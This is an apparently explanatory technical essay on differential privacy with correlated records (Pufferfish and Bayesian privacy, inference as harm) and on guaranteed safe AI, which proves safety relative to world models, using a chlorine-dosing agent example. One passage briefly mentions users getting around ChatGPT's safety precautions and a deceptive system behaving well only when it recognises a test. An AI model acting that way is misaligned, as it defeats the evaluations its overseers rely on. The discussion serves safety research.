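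The attacker who used friendships located people more accurately than the one who ignored them. Liu and colleagues also measured leaked information as the fall in the attacker's uncertainty, which started at 8.38 bits, the same as choosing among about 330 equally likely cells. An attacker who used friendships and knew the patterns of only 3,500 other users gained more information than one who ignored friendships and knew the patterns of all 6,968. Liu and colleagues had proved that an attacker who treats records as independent can gain at most ε. The attacker who used friendships exceeded this limit, so Liu and colleagues concluded that such attackers can violate the guarantee of differential privacy.

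The result doesn't support that conclusion, because they ignored friendships when calculating the attacker's uncertainty before the attack but used them when calculating it afterwards. The measured leak therefore includes everything that friends' locations reveal without any release. At ε = 0 the published centres cannot depend on the data at all. Yet when Dwork's colleague Frank McSherry asked about the leakage at that setting, Liu replied that it was above zero for this attacker because the dependence relationship itself "would leak some information".

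If an attacker already knows every other record, the release can add at most ε on average to what he can infer, however strong the correlations, so any excess must come from the friendships. An attacker who knows only half the records could learn more than ε from the release, because the unknown friends also affect the centres. But the experiment doesn't separate this gain from what he could infer from the friends he already knows. Francis and Wagner (2024) found a related fault in several prominent studies of attacks on anonymised data, which overstated the risk because they had no correct baseline for ordinary statistical inference.

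### The effect of using a record

*Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data* (2016), a blog post by the same researchers, Mittal, Liu and Chakraborty, said that differential privacy assumes independent records in order to provide its guarantees. McSherry gave his broader reply in the comments, where he said that this is untrue. He argued that even if records are correlated, differential privacy still ensures that taking part in the computation will not be what causes a disclosure. Other people may disclose enough to reveal the secret anyway, but differential privacy never promised to prevent that.

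If Bob withholds his record, the true count at his family's address is either 0 or 9, and the attacker's belief can still rise to 71 percent. If he supplies it, that belief can rise to at most 73 percent. Bob's decision therefore has little effect on the attacker's belief, as the definition guarantees.

McSherry distinguishes between data *from* a person, which differential privacy conceals, and data *about* a person, which it may not conceal. Mittal had described someone who removes her genome from a database that still contains a close relative's. McSherry agreed that the relative's genome might reveal her secret, but asked whether she has a right to suppress it. In his view, her genetic information is not solely her secret.

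Tschantz and colleagues put this argument into mathematics. In their example, Ada and her son Byron consider joining a survey about a genetic disease. Byron's status depends on Ada's, so both records carry information about her. There are two ways to ask what happens to the survey's output O if Ada's record D<sub>i</sub> is positive instead of negative. One can *condition* on the record, which means looking at the cases where it happens to be positive. In those cases Byron's record is more likely to be positive too. Or one can *intervene*, which means changing Ada's entry and leaving everything else alone. Tschantz and colleagues write an intervention as "do", and prove that differential privacy is equivalent to

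$$\Pr[O = o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i = d)] \le e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[O = o \mid \mathrm{do}(D_i = d')]$$

for every person i, all values d and d′, every output o and every distribution of the population.

The proof doesn't assume that records are independent. For any fixed values of the other records, the inequality is the definition of differential privacy. Intervening on Ada's record doesn't change how likely those values are, so the inequality still holds after averaging both sides over the same distribution. If we conditioned on Ada's record instead, the two sides would have different distributions for Byron's record, and the averaging step would fail. Conversely, if the inequality holds for every population, it holds for populations where everyone else's records are fixed, and in those cases it is the definition of differential privacy.

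Tschantz and colleagues argue that treating Ada's entry as something that can change on its own doesn't assume the records are independent, because editing one input to a program doesn't edit the others, however closely related the people are. Changing Ada's actual genes, by contrast, could affect both her record and Byron's, and so could have an effect of up to 2ε on the output.

On this view, the theorem still holds when records are correlated. It limits the causal effect of using a record, and a weak causal effect can coexist with a strong association. Tschantz and colleagues trace the dispute to this distinction, and report that both sides accept the underlying mathematics. Differential privacy also limits the association between one person's record and the output to ε if the records are independent, or if the attacker already knows all the others. The critics called these conditions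 hidden assumptions of differential privacy, but they are assumptions of the stronger guarantee about association.

The causal reading still leaves open what counts as a person's data. If Bob had never joined the social network, Alice and Charlie might not have met through him and formed a link. Deleting Bob's record leaves that link in place. A guarantee about the effect of his joining would have to cover the link, which would require a causal model of how friendships form. Tschantz and colleagues think researchers should write such models down and, when in doubt, overestimate the effects. The guarantee would then depend on a model of the world, unlike a guarantee about Bob's record alone.

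### Whether inference is a privacy harm

People still disagree about whether someone loses privacy when others infer a fact about her that they could have inferred without her data. The question became public during the 2020 US census. In a working paper, Kenny and colleagues used census data to predict the race or ethnicity of about 5.8 million registered voters in North Carolina from their surnames and addresses. The predictions were about as accurate with the new differentially private data as with the 2010 data, and they concluded that the new system might not provide universal privacy protection.

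Ten researchers, including Dwork and Naor, replied in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (Bun, Desfontaines, Dwork and colleagues, 2021). They compare the surname predictions to the inference that a smoker has a raised risk of cancer. That inference, like the one Alice's insurer made, relies on a fact about smokers in general. The surname predictions similarly use a pattern in the population, and they change if the person moves across the country. The researchers argue that to call such an inference a breach "is to define science to be a privacy attack". They see the unchanged accuracy as evidence that the system preserved useful statistics, as its designers intended.

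The Census Bureau had treated accurate inference as a warning sign. Its attack on its own 2010 release inferred race and ethnicity with 75 percent precision for 85 percent of respondents. *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack* (2022) reports that the much simpler method of guessing that everyone belongs to their census block's majority group achieves the same precision for 98 percent of respondents on the differentially private release. It calls this a "non-attack" because the census exists partly to show which groups live where. A high success rate is therefore poor evidence of a privacy failure unless we also know how much of it depends on the target's own record.

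McSherry goes further than Bun and colleagues, calling the critics' goal "forgettability" and arguing that preventing inferences would prevent people from using data and making scientific progress. He challenged the critics to explain why forgettability should count as privacy, and as of 2019 Tschantz and colleagues knew of no explicit response. Many researchers still treat inference as a risk. For example, *DeSIA* (Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye, 2025) proposes an attack that infers people's attributes from aggregate statistics, as a way to evaluate how private a release is.

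The smoking example is persuasive partly because the fact is general and worth knowing. Other inferences are harder to defend as science. Tschantz and colleagues discuss a study in which Wang and Kosinski trained a neural network to predict people's sexual orientation from photographs of their faces. If they had trained it with differential privacy, each participant could be confident that his own photograph made little difference to the network. But someone could still use the network against him, or against people who never took part. Refusing to participate would barely help a person who feared this, unless he persuaded many others to refuse as well.

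The noisy count at Bob's address, by contrast, reveals something about ten identifiable people, not a general law about disease. Calling the inference "science" seems wrong, even though it depends little on Bob's own record. A family could reasonably regard the release as a breach of its privacy, and the definition reflects this by assigning the family a total privacy loss of 1.0. There is no obvious group size at which a shared secret becomes a general fact, and the mathematics doesn't provide one.

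Tschantz and colleagues suggest that the causal reading suits an individual deciding whether to contribute her data, while the reading as a limit on inference suits the participants as a group. Mittal worries that engineers apply differential privacy without considering which reading their users expect. He accepts McSherry's distinction between data from a person and data about a person as a useful way to tell the two readings apart.

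An agency can hold the attacker to 52.5 percent about Bob by publishing the count with ε = 0.01, but this raises the typical error from 14 cases to 141. To choose that ε, the agency has to know that the disease infects whole households and that Bob's household has ten members, and no proof about its algorithm can supply those facts.

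## Pufferfish privacy, which writes the assumed adversary into the definition

An agency that knows a disease infects whole households can choose a smaller ε to allow for it, but the definition of differential privacy doesn't require this. In *A rigorous and customizable framework for privacy*, Kifer and Machanavajjhala (2012) proposed Pufferfish, a template for privacy definitions that can include such knowledge. Anyone using the template must state what attackers might believe about the data, and the guarantee then covers attackers with those beliefs.

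### Secrets, pairs and distributions

In the longer journal version, Kifer and Machanavajjhala's *Pufferfish*, an expert on the data specifies three things. The first is a list of *secrets*, statements such as "Bob has flu" that could do harm if an attacker learned whether they were true. The second is a list of pairs of secrets that attackers must not be able to tell apart, such as "Bob has flu" and "Bob doesn't have flu". The third is a set Θ of probability distributions over whole data sets. Each distribution θ in Θ represents an attacker who believes that the data were drawn from θ.

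A randomised algorithm M satisfies *ε-Pufferfish privacy* if

$$\Pr[M(D) = \omega \mid s_i, \theta] \le e^{\varepsilon} \cdot \Pr[M(D) = \omega \mid s_j, \theta]$$

for every output ω, every listed pair of secrets in either order, and every θ in Θ that gives both secrets a positive probability. In differential privacy the data sets are fixed and only the algorithm is random. Here the data set D is random too, so the inequality takes account of everything that Bob's flu implies about other people's records. By Bayes' rule, it means that no attacker in Θ can change the odds between the two secrets by more than a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>.

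The pairs let an agency decide what to protect. If it pairs "Bob has cancer" with "Bob has AIDS" but leaves out "Bob is healthy", attackers may learn that Bob is ill but not which disease he has. Pairs also help with quantities that have no upper limit, such as income, where differential privacy would need infinite noise to protect a total. If the agency only wants to stop attackers from estimating anyone's income to within k dollars, Laplace noise with scale 4k/ε is enough, provided that incomes are independent.

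For Bob's household of ten, the agency would put into Θ a distribution in which either all ten people are infected or none are. The count is then 10 if Bob has the disease and 0 if he doesn't. To keep the odds within a factor of e<sup>0.1</sup>, the noise has to hide a difference of 10, which gives the same typical error of 141 cases as setting ε to 0.01 by hand. The noise is no smaller, but the agency has now written down its assumption about households, so an epidemiologist can dispute it.

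Sometimes the definition rules out any useful release. In an example from Kifer and Machanavajjhala, students take an oral exam in order of their ID numbers, and the school publishes a noisy count of how many have finished. Suppose there are 200 students, ε is 0.1 and the published figure is 40. The last student has finished only if all 200 have, so she almost certainly hasn't. The release still satisfies differential privacy. Pufferfish privacy against attackers who know the order would require all 201 possible counts to produce nearly the same distribution of published figures, so the school couldn't publish a useful one.

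### Differential privacy as a special case

Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that differential privacy is a special case of Pufferfish privacy. In this case, the pairs are "Bob's record is in the data and has value t" and "Bob has no record in the data", for every person and every t. The set Θ contains every distribution in which each person's presence and record are independent of everyone else's. With these choices, an algorithm satisfies ε-Pufferfish privacy if and only if it satisfies ε-differential privacy.

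The proof averages over the other people's records, as Tschantz and colleagues' causal proof did, with independence in place of intervention.

A companion theorem shows that this set cannot be enlarged. If Θ contains even one distribution with dependent records, some differentially private algorithm will let an attacker's odds change by more than a factor of e<sup>ε</sup>.

The abstract of the 2012 paper described this result as a proof that differential privacy assumes independence between records. The journal version instead describes a connection between differential privacy and attackers who believe that records are independent. The later wording is better because independence is needed only to interpret ε as a limit on what attackers learn. The two theorems identify exactly which attackers this interpretation holds for.

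### Attackers outside the assumed set

A useful Θ cannot include every possible attacker's beliefs, because allowing all distributions leads back to the no-free-lunch theorem. *Pufferfish Privacy Mechanisms for Correlated Data* (Song, Wang and Chaudhuri, 2016) works out how much protection the guarantee still gives against an attacker whose beliefs lie outside Θ.

The *max-divergence* measures the distance between two distributions p and q as the largest value of ln(p(x)/q(x)) over all outcomes x. If p gives three outcomes the probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6, and q gives them 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, the max-divergence of p from q is ln 2, because p makes the second outcome twice as likely as q does.

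Their theorem concerns an algorithm M that is ε-Pufferfish private for a closed set Θ (one that includes its own limit points) and an attacker whose belief θ̃ is not in Θ. For every listed pair of secrets and every output ω,

$$e^{-(\varepsilon + 2\Delta)} \le \frac{\Pr[M(D) = \omega \mid s_i, \tilde\theta]}{\Pr[M(D) = \omega \mid s_j, \tilde\theta]} \le e^{\varepsilon + 2\Delta},$$

where

$$\Delta = \inf_{\theta \in \Theta} \; \max_{s} \; D(\tilde\theta_{|s}, \theta_{|s}).$$

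Here θ<sub>|s</sub> is the distribution θ conditioned on the secret s being true, and D is the max-divergence between the two distributions, in whichever direction is larger. Δ measures how far the attacker's belief is from the closest member of Θ. When both are conditioned on the same secret, the probabilities they assign to a data set differ by a factor of e<sup>Δ</sup> in the worst case over all secrets and data sets.

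The 2Δ arises because switching from θ to θ̃ changes the probability of each data set, and so of each output, by at most a factor of e<sup>Δ</sup>. The switch can raise the numerator and lower the denominator by up to that factor each. The table applies the theorem at ε = 0.1 to an attacker who initially believes there is a 50 percent chance that Bob is infected.

| Largest disagreement, e<sup>Δ</sup> | Privacy loss, ε + 2Δ | Highest belief after the release |
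|---|---|---|
| 1 (belief in the set) | 0.10 | 52.5% |
| 1.05 | 0.20 | 54.9% |
| 1.5 | 0.91 | 71.3% |
| 2 | 1.49 | 81.6% |
| 10 | 4.71 | 99.1% |

A wrong assumption here weakens the guarantee by a known amount, as it did for the dosing agent, where the amount depended on the distance d. But max-divergence is a much stricter measure than total variation distance, because it depends on the worst data set, however improbable.

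Suppose an agency assumes that 1,000 people each have a 10 percent chance of flu, independently, and an attacker thinks the chance is 10.1 percent. Their estimates for any one person are close, but given one person's status, their probabilities that the other 999 are all infected differ by a factor of 1.01<sup>999</sup>, or about 21,000. So Δ is 9.9, and the theorem's bound on privacy loss is about 20. The actual loss from a noisy count at ε = 0.1 would still be 0.1, because the records are independent. The agency can remove the discrepancy by putting every independent distribution into Θ, which requires no extra noise.

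The theorem gives no protection if the attacker considers something possible that every distribution in Θ rules out. If the agency assumes that Bob's household is always infected together, and an attacker allows a one-in-a-million chance that one member escapes infection, Δ is infinite. An algorithm with no other guarantee could then fail badly, but the agency's noise also satisfies differential privacy with ε = 0.01 for each record, so group privacy limits the loss to 0.1 for any pattern of infection among the ten members.

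Kifer and Machanavajjhala describe algorithms of this riskier kind. When Θ contains only one distribution, an algorithm can sometimes publish a count and certify that it is exact, as long as the count is close to what the distribution predicts. They call this a very weak form of privacy because it guarantees little if the distribution is wrong. They add that a publisher so sure of the distribution could publish the distribution instead of the data.

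### Noise, composition and the choice of the set

Song and colleagues also gave the first algorithm that works for any Pufferfish definition. It finds the distribution of the true answer under each secret in a pair, then calculates the farthest that any probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. It adds noise in proportion to that distance.

In one example, four people interact, and the number infected is 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 with probabilities 0.1, 0.15, 0.5, 0.15 and 0.1. Learning that Alice is infected shifts this distribution upwards, but no probability has to move by more than 2 infections. Laplace noise with scale 2/ε is therefore enough, whereas group privacy would need 4/ε. For Bob's household, the longest move is 10, so the method needs as much noise as group privacy. *Noise Reduction for Pufferfish Privacy* (2026) finds that a later algorithm based on the same idea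 still adds more noise than necessary.

Pufferfish guarantees also don't always compose. Suppose the only secret is whether Bob has flu, and Θ contains a single distribution in which his neighbour Carol has a 50 percent chance of flu whether or not Bob has it. Publishing Carol's status reveals nothing about Bob's, and neither does publishing whether the two match, since a match is equally likely whether or not Bob has flu. Each release has a privacy loss of zero, but together they reveal Bob's status with certainty.

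The guarantee fails because the first release changes what attackers believe. Once Carol's status is public, nobody thinks of it as a coin toss, so everyone who reads the second release is outside the assumed set. Kifer and Machanavajjhala prove that an expert can always add a distribution to Θ without breaking composition if each secret leaves only one possible data set under that distribution. An attacker with these beliefs already knows everything except the secret and has nothing else to learn from an earlier release. Attackers of this kind are enough to generate differential privacy, which is why its losses simply add up across releases.

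For some structured data, the right algorithm can restore composition. Song and colleagues consider a record of one person's activity over time. To protect the activity at one moment, their algorithm adds enough noise to hide the moments near it, plus some extra to cover its weak influence on distant moments. If every release uses the same division between near and distant moments, K releases with a privacy loss of ε each have a total loss of at most Kε.

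Somebody still has to choose Θ. If the set is too narrow, the guarantee leaves out attackers who matter, and if it is too broad, the output is mostly noise. Researchers who try to prove an AI system safe under a whole set of world models face the same choice. Kifer and Machanavajjhala suggest a compromise called *hedging privacy*, in which the publisher names a best guess and gives it a small weight, such as 0.001. The set then contains every mixture of that guess with another distribution. Protection weakens very little against an attacker whose own model fits the data well, but an attacker whose model fits much worse than the publisher's may draw false conclusions that the guarantee doesn't limit. Hedging privacy still doesn't cover Bob's household, because every distribution in the mixtures draws people's records independently.

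### Bayesian differential privacy

Yang, Sato and Nakagawa proposed *Bayesian differential privacy*, a form of Pufferfish privacy for correlated records. It takes a distribution for the data and considers every attacker who knows the exact values of none, some or all of the records other than the target's. For each attacker, the probability of any output may differ by at most a factor of e<sup>ε</sup> between any two values of the target's record.

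The range of attackers matters because the attacker who knows least can learn the most from a data release. *Impact of Prior Knowledge and Data Correlation on Privacy Leakage* (Li, Ren and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with two yes-or-no records that are always equal and a noisy count of the yeses. An attacker who knows one record already knows the other and learns nothing from the count, while an attacker who knows neither can learn about both.

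Including the better-informed attackers also has a benefit. Bayesian differential privacy forbids revealing that Bob and Carol have the same status, because someone who knew Carol's could then work out Bob's. Lange, Guerra-Balboa and colleagues (2025) report in *Balancing Privacy and Utility in Correlated Data* that the definition composes as differential privacy does. Their group, based mainly at the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, studied how much accuracy is lost by satisfying it.

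If the algorithm must guard against every possible correlation, the no-free-lunch problem returns. At ε = 1, any margin of error that holds 90 percent of the time must be more than half the full range of answers.

Lange and colleagues therefore limit the correlation by assuming that the records fall into separate groups of at most m and can depend on each other only within a group. They prove that an ε-differentially private algorithm then has a Bayesian privacy loss of at most mε, as group privacy suggests. They also prove that no smaller bound holds in general, even if the correlation coefficient is close to zero.

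A medical version of their example shows how this can happen. Ann has about a one in 10,000 chance of having a rare disease. Her brother has a 99 percent chance of a certain symptom if she has the disease, and a 1 percent chance if she doesn't. The correlation coefficient is only 0.10 because the disease is so rare. But a noisy count of yeses at ε = 0.1 gives Ann a privacy loss of 0.198, almost the maximum of 0.2. An agency that found a small correlation coefficient would have learned very little about the risk to her.

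Stronger assumptions allow better bounds. Suppose people's heights follow a joint normal distribution with equal variances, no correlation exceeds ρ, and the curator clips each height to a fixed range. Laplace noise that would give a loss of ε for independent heights then gives a loss of at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{m^2}{4(1/\rho - m + 2)}\right)\varepsilon,$$

provided that ρ(m − 2) is less than 1. Lange and colleagues tested this on 897 records from Francis Galton's historical data on the heights of parents and children, with m = 3 and ρ = 0.275. The factor is 1.85 instead of 3. By their formulas, at a privacy loss of 1 the average height would be off by more than 1.6 centimetres one time in twenty. The general bound would give 2.5 centimetres, and ignoring the correlation would give 0.8. All this depends on m, so the figure of 1.85 would be wrong if more than three family members' heights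 were correlated.

Their other model is a *Markov chain*, a sequence where each state depends on the past only through the previous state. If every transition is possible and the chain has settled into its long-run distribution, the loss is at most ε + 4 ln γ, where γ is the ratio of the largest transition probability to the smallest. This bound doesn't grow with the length of the sequence. They applied it to step counts from one person's activity monitor, which labelled 17,568 five-minute periods as active or inactive. For a total loss of 10, the error in the number of active periods would exceed 2 less than 5% of the time. Under the general bound, the corresponding error would be about 5,300.

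The accuracy is impressive, but the privacy guarantee is very weak. In these data γ is 7.54, so the bound on privacy loss can't go below 4 ln γ, or about 8.1, no matter how much noise the curator adds. A loss of 10 lets an attacker's belief rise from 50 to 99.995 percent. Lange and colleagues cite experiments in which settings between 5 and 20 withstood certain attacks, but those results don't guarantee protection against other attacks.

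They limited the group size partly because a person's genome resembles those of relatives far more than those of the general population. They tested no genomic data, however, so the consequences for genomes remain unknown. In her doctoral dissertation, *A Formal Study of Differential Privacy in Complex and Correlated Data*, Guerra Balboa (2026) calls the bounds "a principled first step". She also finds that existing measures of reconstruction attacks overstate the risk because they count what attackers could have inferred from other information. The Gowalla result also lacked a baseline for such inferences, which undermined it.

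### Why a realistic attacker can be a bad assumption

Differential privacy protects people even from an attacker who knows every record but one. Few real attackers know that much, and assuming a weaker one would allow more accurate results. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (Desfontaines, Krahmer and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a referendum with 10 million voters. If no attacker knows more than 99 percent of the votes, at least 100,000 remain unknown. Suppose those votes are independent and each is equally likely to be yes or no. One person's vote then usually changes the probability of the exact result by less than 2 percent, so the unknown votes hide it as added noise would. Differential privacy would still forbid publishing the exact result.

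Steinke and Ullman (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy*, warn that such assumptions are fragile. They distinguish assumptions about nature, which describe how the data arise, from assumptions about the adversary. If an employer learns that two of its staff have expensive medical conditions, that identifies nobody. But if it then discovers that there was only one such person before its newest employee arrived, it can infer that the new employee is the second. An assumption about what the employer knows can become false years after the release, which is irreversible.

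Even a model that is exactly right about the data can fail to protect people. Steinke and Ullman describe a data set in which each person has many features and one secret label, all of them independent coin tosses recorded as +1 or −1. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature. The released number is the sum, over all the people, of each person's label times the weighted sum of her features.

Suppose there are 100 people with 10,000 features each. If the analyst chose weights of +1 and −1 without knowing the data, one person would typically change the total by only about 100, so noise of that size would seem sufficient. But an attacker who knows Alice's features can use them as the weights. Her weighted sum is then 10,000, and her label determines whether it counts as positive or negative. The other 99 people's contributions mostly cancel out, typically leaving about 1,000, so the sign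 of the total almost certainly reveals her label. The attacker doesn't need to know every feature, and with genetic data a relative's genome might be enough. Differential privacy would require noise of around 10,000, which would hide Alice's contribution.

Correlated data can also make a privacy definition treat a more dangerous attacker as weaker. Desfontaines and colleagues examine *distributional differential privacy*, a definition designed for attackers with partial knowledge. It counts an algorithm as private if a simulator without access to Alice's record can produce nearly the same output. If every record in the database has an exact duplicate, the simulator can restore Alice's record by copying its duplicate, so an algorithm that publishes the entire database without noise satisfies the definition with ε = 0. Stronger dependence between records lets the simulator predict the missing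 record better, which lowers ε even though an attacker could exploit the same dependence.

The problem remains if we change Alice's record after generating the data and leave its duplicate alone, as in Tschantz and colleagues' causal reading. Desfontaines's doctoral thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, includes a counterexample from Adam Smith. If every record appears three times, an algorithm can spot the altered copy, correct it to match the other two, and publish everything. Its output doesn't depend on the change, so it too passes with ε = 0.

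The thesis proposes using these definitions only when the attacker's partial knowledge is independent of the secret. Attackers who know more are then always at least as strong as those who know less. But the curator may have to promise less to meet this condition. If couples tend to vote alike and an attacker may know how Alice's husband voted, Alice's vote alone cannot be the secret. The curator can instead protect both votes together, or only whether Alice voted the same way as her husband.

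Steinke and Ullman recommend using assumptions about the data to estimate accuracy rather than to prove privacy. Suppose an analyst wants the average wealth of 100 Amazon employees and believes that none of them is a billionaire. If she adds less noise because of that belief, an average above one billion dollars would reveal that Jeff Bezos is probably among them. She can instead cap every value at a fixed limit before averaging and add enough noise to hide any one person's capped value. If one of the employees is a billionaire after all, her average will be too low, but the privacy guarantee will still hold.

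## Guaranteed safe AI, which proves safety relative to a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues ask AI developers for a mathematical description of every effect of their system that bears on safety. They call a system *guaranteed safe AI* if it comes with such a description, a safety specification and a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to that description. The dosing agent is a small example. The description has to cover much more than Pufferfish privacy requires of an agency, which has to write down what attackers might believe.

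Researchers proposed guaranteed safe AI because they doubt that testing can rule out rare or deliberate failures. OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for several months, yet users got around its safety precautions within a day of its release. A deceptive system might also recognise a test and behave well only during it. The researchers compare AI today to early bridge building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4 percent per decade. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to the proposal, because users and AI systems may deliberately look for weaknesses in safety measures, unlike traffic on a bridge.

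### Three conditions

Their Definition 3.1 allows a single world model, a set of them or a probability distribution over them, and the same goes for specifications. It sets three conditions:

1. The specification encodes society's criteria for acceptable risk, which people should ideally settle by collective deliberation.
2. The verifier provides a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model.
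3. The world model covers all potential future effects of the system and its environment that are relevant to the specification and, if feasible, overapproximates them conservatively.

A proof can establish the second condition but not the third, because the third compares the model with the world. The word "relevant" keeps the modelling task finite. The dosing agent's specification concerns water leaving the works, so its model can ignore the town's pipes but must include everything in the river that consumes chlorine.

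Under this definition, a guarantee can be a proof of zero risk, an upper bound on the probability of harm, or an estimate of such a bound that becomes accurate as the computer runs for longer. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10. Ad hoc testing is level 1, and automated searches for inputs that cause failures are levels 4 and 5. At level 8 the developer knows how much of the system's possible behaviour the search has covered, and at level 9 the verifier gives a bound on failure that is certain to be correct relative to the model. They think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

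The guarantee doesn't depend on how the AI system was built or on whether anyone understands it. The dosing agent could be an opaque neural network, as long as the verifier checks each dose before the pumps deliver it.

### From no world model to every possible world

Dalrymple and colleagues also rank world models in levels, by how much safety each kind would provide if it worked. The last column of the table shows how these levels apply to the dosing agent.

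| Level | World model | What it could mean for the dosing agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions implicit in the training data | A network trained on past doses and water tests |
| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | A neural network that imitates EPANET |
| 2 | A machine-learned generator of probabilistic causal models, tested against models that people have made | Software that proposes equations for chlorine decay and gives enough weight to the published ones |
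| 3 | Probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited | The same equations after water chemists have checked each one |
| 4 | Models formally verified as sound abstractions of physical laws | Equations with a proof that they allow for everything the underlying chemistry can do |
| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in all possible worlds | A proof that the software never orders more than a fixed dose |

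Levels 0 and 5 both lack a world model. Level 0 still relies on assumptions about the world, but nobody has written them down, whereas the proof at level 5 doesn't need any. Differential privacy doesn't need any either, because every probability in its definition comes from the algorithm. These guarantees are limited, though, because without a world model a verifier can check only how a system's outputs depend on its inputs. For example, a cap on the dose holds whatever the river's condition, but it doesn't ensure that the water is safe to drink.

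Level 4 rests on the view that current physics is completely accurate in certain domains. A proof relative to that physics would hold in the real world as long as the system stays inside those domains, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest adding this requirement to the specification. That turns an assumption into something the verifier can check, but it works only for conditions the system controls. For example, the specification can forbid the dosing agent to use doses at which the chemistry is uncertain, but it can't prevent a heatwave. The computation would also be immense. To reduce it, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest building models out of simpler ones, as scientists treat a fluid as made of molecules and molecules as made of atoms.

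Proponents of guaranteed safe AI expect that AI will have to write or learn much of the model for complex environments. Language models could write it as a program that people can read, or a learning system could infer a distribution over many possible models, an idea developed in work on Bayesian safety bounds. A single guarantee may combine models of different rigor, such as a rigorous model of the sensors and a looser one of the people involved. If the outcome depends on both, the guarantee is no more reliable than the looser model.

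### Models that allow more than can happen

A sound model doesn't have to predict what will happen. A *sound overapproximation* is a model that allows everything the real system could do, and possibly more. Let R(x) be the set of states that could really follow state x, and let M(x) be the set that the model allows. The model is sound if

$$R(x) \subseteq M(x) \quad \text{for every state } x.$$

Every real run is then also a run of the model, so whatever the verifier proves about all the model's runs is true of the real ones. The framework paper uses a more general definition, which allows random steps and lets one state of the model represent many states of the world.

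Suppose the dosing agent must choose a dose before it knows how much chlorine the river's organic matter will consume. A model that forecasts consumption of exactly 1.7 milligrams per litre will nearly always be wrong, but one that forecasts a range of 0.5 to 3.0 could be right every day. The specification requires the chlorine left in the water, which is the dose minus the consumption, to be between 0.2 and 4.0 milligrams per litre. Any dose from 3.2 to 4.5 meets that requirement for every level of consumption in the forecast range.

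Widening the range makes the model more likely to be sound but leaves the agent fewer doses to choose from. If consumption could reach 4.0, only doses from 4.2 to 4.5 would be safe. If it could reach 5.0, no dose would be safe in every case, and the verifier would have to reject them all. Curators face the same difficulty when they choose a set of attackers for Pufferfish privacy, except that more caution means adding more noise instead of rejecting more doses.

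Dalrymple and colleagues doubt that anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both readable and highly accurate, since such a model would itself be a general artificial intelligence. They therefore recommend *nondeterminism*, in which the model lists a set of things a person might do without assigning them probabilities. The verifier must then prove that the specification holds for every behaviour in the set.

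For example, suppose the night operators sometimes change the agent's dose by up to 0.5 in either direction. With consumption between 0.5 and 3.0, any dose from 3.7 to 4.0 is still safe whatever change they make, and nobody has to work out why they make it. If they might change it by up to 0.7, no dose is safe against every possible change. If they might switch off the pump, no guarantee about chlorine is possible. So nondeterminism removes the need to predict people, but a useful guarantee still has to assume limits on what they do.

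Nora Ammann, one of the framework's co-authors, says the approach favors accuracy over exactness. A model that only bounds a temperature below 50 degrees can be entirely correct. Another of her examples, a table-tennis robot that Google DeepMind trained in simulation, fits less well. The engineers represented the soft rubber of the bat with three extra springs, and the simulation was good enough for the robot to beat most people. As Ammann acknowledges, nobody has certified how far the springs can differ from the rubber, so the model is a useful approximation but not a sound one.

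### A small chance of error at every step

Where a model isn't certain to be sound, Dalrymple and colleagues propose including the uncertainty in the guarantee. They give a simple example in a footnote. Suppose a specification covers n steps, and there is reason to believe that the model is wrong with probability at most δ at each step. (This δ is the model's error rate and has nothing to do with the δ in relaxed versions of differential privacy.) If a policy provably satisfies the specification within the model, they conclude, it satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least

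$$(1 - \delta)^n.$$

With δ = 10⁻⁴ and n = 10,000, this is about 37 percent. The dosing agent takes one step a day, so 10,000 steps take about 27 years. A model that is right on 9,999 days out of 10,000 therefore supports a guarantee that will probably fail within that time. To reach 99 percent over the same period, δ would have to be about one in a million, and even ten years of daily records are too few to reliably detect an error that small.

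The formula requires δ to limit the chance of error at each step given everything that has happened before it. By the chain rule of probability, the chance of no errors in n steps is the chance of none at step 1, times the chance of none at step 2 given none at step 1, and so on. If each factor is at least 1 − δ, the product is at least (1 − δ)ⁿ, even if the errors aren't independent.

An average error rate doesn't provide this. Suppose engineers know only that the model is wrong on one day in 10,000 on average. Three patterns of error are all consistent with that figure:

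| How the errors occur | Chance of no error in 10,000 days |
|---|---|
| Exactly one day in every 10,000, chosen at random, goes wrong | 0% |
| Each day goes wrong independently | 37% |
| Either all 10,000 days go wrong together, with probability 1 in 10,000, or none does | 99.99% |

In the first row, an error becomes more likely with each error-free day. If the first 9,999 days pass without an error, an error on the last day is certain, so no small δ bounds the chance of error given the past. The last row has the same average, but nearly all runs are error-free because the errors are concentrated in a few disastrous runs.

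Real errors are often clustered. If the river model fails only during algal blooms that last 20 days, an average of one wrong day in 10,000 means a 95 percent chance of no bloom in 27 years, much better than 37 percent. But each failure then lasts 20 days, which is far worse for the town than a single bad day. A guarantee about the chance of any failure doesn't distinguish between the two.

The same formula works for probabilistic models. Suppose the model's forecast for the next step, after any history, is within total variation distance δ of the true probabilities. We can then pair the model's random draws with the world's so that they differ at each step with probability at most δ, a technique called *coupling*. The two runs then agree at all n steps with probability at least (1 − δ)ⁿ. A policy that is safe with probability p in the model is therefore safe in the world with probability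 at least p − 1 + (1 − δ)ⁿ. If p is 1, this is the result in the footnote.

### Why a search for good plans finds the model's errors

The figure for δ must also hold for the plans the system actually chooses. A system that searches for good plans within a model tends to choose plans the model is wrong about.

Suppose the waterworks wants to spend as little as possible on chlorine. The dosing agent generates many candidate plans for the day, the verifier rejects any that are unsafe according to the world model, and the agent picks the cheapest remaining plan. Half the candidates are unsafe in reality, and because of gaps in the model, each unsafe plan has a one in 10,000 chance of passing. With a million candidates, about 500,000 safe plans and 50 unsafe ones pass. An inspector who samples accepted plans at random will find that only about 0.01 percent are unsafe.

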